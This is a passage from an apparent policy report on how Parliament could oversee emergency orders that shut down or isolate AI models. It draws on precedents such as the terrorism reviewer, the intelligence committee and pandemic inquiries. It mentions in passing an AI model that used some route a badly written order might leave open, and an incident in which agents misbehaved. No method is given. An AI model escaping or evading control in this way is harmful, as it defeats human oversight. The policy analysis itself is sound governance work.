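The deadline made politicians list the powers they still needed during the crisis, which is rare, and the list was shorter than before. But the change of majority mattered at least as much as the rule, because the three parties could have lifted the declaration by an ordinary vote. The same rule had led to two renewals under the old government.

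### Amendments and guaranteed time

Legislators achieve more when they can amend a measure. French members shortened the limit on house arrest in 2016, whereas MPs renewing the Coronavirus Act could not change its terms. Amendments still need a majority, but being able to propose them makes rebellion less risky, because a backbencher can vote to exempt hospitals from an order without voting to end it.

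Amendments could also do damage. If MPs rewrote the technical part of an order isolating an AI model, they might leave open the route the model had used. It would be safer to let them change only how long an order lasts and which services it exempts.

Legal guarantees of debating time have a poor record. Congress mostly ignores its duty to reconsider each emergency every six months, and British courts will not order Parliament to hold a debate. But those courts can rule that an order has lapsed and refuse to convict a company for disobeying it. A deadline for approval is therefore much easier to enforce than a promise of a debate, though an Act should still set a minimum length for the debate so that ministers cannot offer only 90 minutes.

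### The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation

Britain has had outside reviewers of its terrorism laws since the late 1970s. The current reviewer, like most of the others, is a senior barrister who works part time with a small staff. The reviewer sees secret papers, talks to police, intelligence officers and people affected by the powers, and reports every year. Ministers must lay the reports before Parliament. The reviewer cannot stop anything, but some recommendations have become law.

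| What the reviewer said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lord Carlile, 2000s: police overused a power to search people without suspicion | Ministers restricted it in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it, and Parliament repealed it in 2012 |
| David Anderson, 2014: ministers should need stronger evidence to impose TPIMs, but should be able to move suspects to another area | A 2015 Act did both |
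| Anderson, 2015: one new surveillance law, with judges approving warrants | The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, though ministers kept a role in approving warrants |
| Anderson, 2016: a panel of technical experts to advise on surveillance | The same Act created one |
| Anderson: bans on terrorist groups should expire unless ministers renew them | The government refused |
| Jonathan Hall, 2020: no clear case for weakening the evidence test for TPIMs | Parliament weakened it in 2021, but less than ministers had proposed |

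This is a better record than that of any of Parliament's renewal debates, partly because of timing. Anderson published his surveillance report in June 2015, when the government already needed to replace an expiring law. A reviewer who has studied the subject for years can give ministers and peers a detailed proposal when they need one.

Governments also choose which advice to take. They accepted Anderson's advice to restore forced relocation, a power they probably wanted anyway, and later reversed part of the stricter evidence test he had recommended. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, which raises doubts about the reviewer's independence. Critics thought Lord Carlile was too close to ministers when he supported letting police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, a proposal MPs rejected. The reviewer's annual reports also come too late to affect an order that lasts two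 weeks.

An equivalent for AI would need technical staff as well as a lawyer. It should not rely on AISI alone, because AISI may have advised the minister to give the order.

### A committee that can see secrets

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each House appoints the members drawn from it, and the members choose their chair.

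The record of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee on the treatment of detainees after 2001 shows how much its findings depend on the evidence it receives. In 2007 the committee largely cleared the intelligence agencies of involvement in American secret detentions, but the agencies had not given it all the relevant papers. In 2018, with far more documents, it found 232 cases in which British officers had supplied questions or intelligence to allies after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. The Prime Minister refused to let it question the officers involved, so it ended the inquiry early. The government replaced its guidance to officers the following year, which was a real change but came more than a decade after most of the events.

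Prime ministers also control when the public sees the committee's reports. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not publish it before the December election, and it came out only in July 2020, after a new committee had formed.

This design is particularly weak for AI shutdowns, which might last for months. The committee normally needs the Prime Minister's agreement to examine an operation, and the operation must be over, so the committee could be unable to demand papers about a shutdown until the order had ended. A law could solve this by making ministers send the committee every direction, with the full reasons, within a day or two. The law would also need to let the committee publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported the order. Otherwise members, like their predecessors who knew about the telecoms directions, could not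 tell anyone what they knew.

### Inquiries and judges

Canada's Emergencies Act makes a public inquiry automatic, and the Rouleau Commission reported within a year. Elsewhere, governments decide whether to hold an inquiry and what it covers. New Zealand's first Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2024. A second phase, with a budget of just over NZ$14 million, followed because two smaller parties had secured it in their coalition agreements (Neville 2026, *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*).

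RNZ (2026) lists the second phase's recommendations, which include a law defining the scope and limits of emergency powers in a future pandemic. In July 2026 the government declined another proposal, for public bodies to report every year on whether they were ready for a pandemic. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) said this decision weakened accountability. So the British and New Zealand governments have each avoided committing to at least one standing duty that an inquiry proposed.

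A full inquiry into every AI order would be excessive. Air accident investigation is a cheaper model, since international rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a fuller one later. An equivalent investigative body for AI incidents could start work without a minister's decision and would keep its expertise from one case to the next.

Judges have the power that inquiries lack, but they usually rule late. Norton and Knight concluded in a 2024 report for ICNL, a civic-freedoms nonprofit, that New Zealand's courts upheld most of the government's Covid-19 measures and gave ministers particular latitude early on. A group of New Zealanders stranded abroad did win part of its case against the border rules in 2022, when the High Court found that the lottery for quarantine places had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return. By then the government was already lifting most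 restrictions.

Judges can work faster, as judicial commissioners do when they review some urgent surveillance warrants within three working days. A judge who reviewed a shutdown that quickly would have little evidence and would probably approve most orders. Ministers would still have to write down their reasons for the review while they remembered them.

### Objections to strict oversight

Fear of later blame may make a minister wait too long, since people can see the harm a shutdown does but not the disaster it prevents. The available cases suggest that this does not always happen. New Zealand's government agreed to the opposition-led committee on the day it began one of the world's strictest lockdowns, and Canada's cabinet used an Act that guaranteed votes and an inquiry. But both governments had days to decide, and a minister facing an AI incident may have only an hour.

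The best way to reduce this bias is to make ministers report on every serious AI incident, whether or not they acted, so that they have to defend waiting as well as acting. The first report should also record what the minister knew at the time, so that MPs do not judge the decision only by what investigators found later.

Publication may help attackers by showing them which weakness they had found. This justifies withholding technical detail for a while, but not hiding the order itself. A public notice could report the shutdown, its legal grounds and the services affected, while a security-cleared committee received everything else. Someone other than the minister should decide every few months whether the rest still needs to be secret. If the order covered only one model at one company, even a short notice could alert an attacker, so the committee would need the power to delay publication.

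A lapse may come in the middle of a crisis, as it did in Germany. A British government with a majority would nearly always win the vote, so the more likely danger is an accident like the clerical mistake that let a self-isolation rule lapse in the winter of 2021–22. The last-resort clause that Sobel proposed in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would partly address this, because it would require a data centre to report on the incident and fix the cause before reopening. If that condition survived the lapse, the system would not come back on automatically. The condition would need its own deadline, or officials could keep a system off indefinitely by never agreeing that it had been met.

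The hardest problem is that strict rules may lead ministers to avoid formal orders altogether. A minister can telephone a company and ask it to switch off a model. The company may agree because it depends on the government for contracts or goodwill, and Parliament would not learn of the request. Formal powers are not always necessary. For example, telecoms operators began planning to remove Huawei equipment before ministers had the power to order it.

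Companies have a reason to prefer a formal order, because customers may sue a data centre that cuts them off voluntarily, while a legal direction gives it a defence. An AI developer that restricts only one feature has less need of that protection, since its contracts probably allow the restriction. A law could therefore require ministers to record any request to shut down or restrict a system, and let companies report such requests to the cleared committee. The law could not catch every hint, but a minister who concealed a request would be breaking a clear rule.

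The same duties would have to apply to clause 43 and vendor-related directions. Otherwise a minister could avoid a debate about a shutdown by ordering each customer to stop using the model.

### Strengthening a seven-day duty for AI shutdowns

The table lists what Parliament could add to the last-resort clause's seven-day report and debate. The judgements in it are this report's own, based on the cases above. No country has tried the whole combination on AI.

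| Added feature | What it would change | Past failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lapses after 28 calendar days unless both Houses approve it | Ministers must defend the order or lose it | American emergencies that last for decades | A mistake could end a necessary order |
| Members can shorten the order or exempt services | Backbenchers can object without ending it | All-or-nothing votes on the Coronavirus Act | A bad exemption could leave the danger in place |
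| The Act sets a minimum of three hours' debate | Ministers cannot cut the debate short | The 90-minute renewal debates | Less time for other urgent business |
| A cleared committee gets the full order within two days and can publish an opinion | Someone outside government sees every order | Secret telecoms directions | Risk of leaks |
| A public committee with an opposition majority starts automatically | Ministers face questions within days | Canada's late committee and New Zealand's early closure | Ministers' time, and partisan hearings |
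| A second report within 90 days gives the technical findings | Parliament learns whether the suspicion was right | Covid-19 reports that left out wrongful charges | Staff time during repairs |
| A standing reviewer studies all orders | Lessons reach the next law | Renewal debates without evidence | Salaries, and reliance on one person |
| A judge reviews the order within three working days | An unlawful order can end early | A Canadian ruling that took 23 months | Thin evidence, so judges may defer |
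| Ministers record informal requests and decisions not to act | Parliament can see what ministers did without an order | Reporting duties that apply only to formal orders | Paperwork, and less candid talks with companies |

These features work better together. Members cannot sensibly vote on an order if they are not allowed to see the evidence for it, but they could vote once the cleared committee had told them whether the evidence supported the order. New Zealand's rule, under which the vote waits until a committee has reported or missed its deadline, would suit this well. The cleared committee and the second report should be the easiest to add because they would need few resources and would not limit how quickly a minister could act. The lapse rule would restrain ministers most, although a government with a large majority could treat the vote as a formality.

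Parliament would also have to decide how long its approval should last. If a minister had ordered a shutdown on 28 July 2026, the day AISI discovered its incident, and MPs had voted on day 28, they would have had to approve or reject the order without knowing why the agents had behaved as they did. AISI published its detailed analysis on day 87. If the first approval had lasted only 60 days, MPs would have voted again on day 88, with that analysis available.
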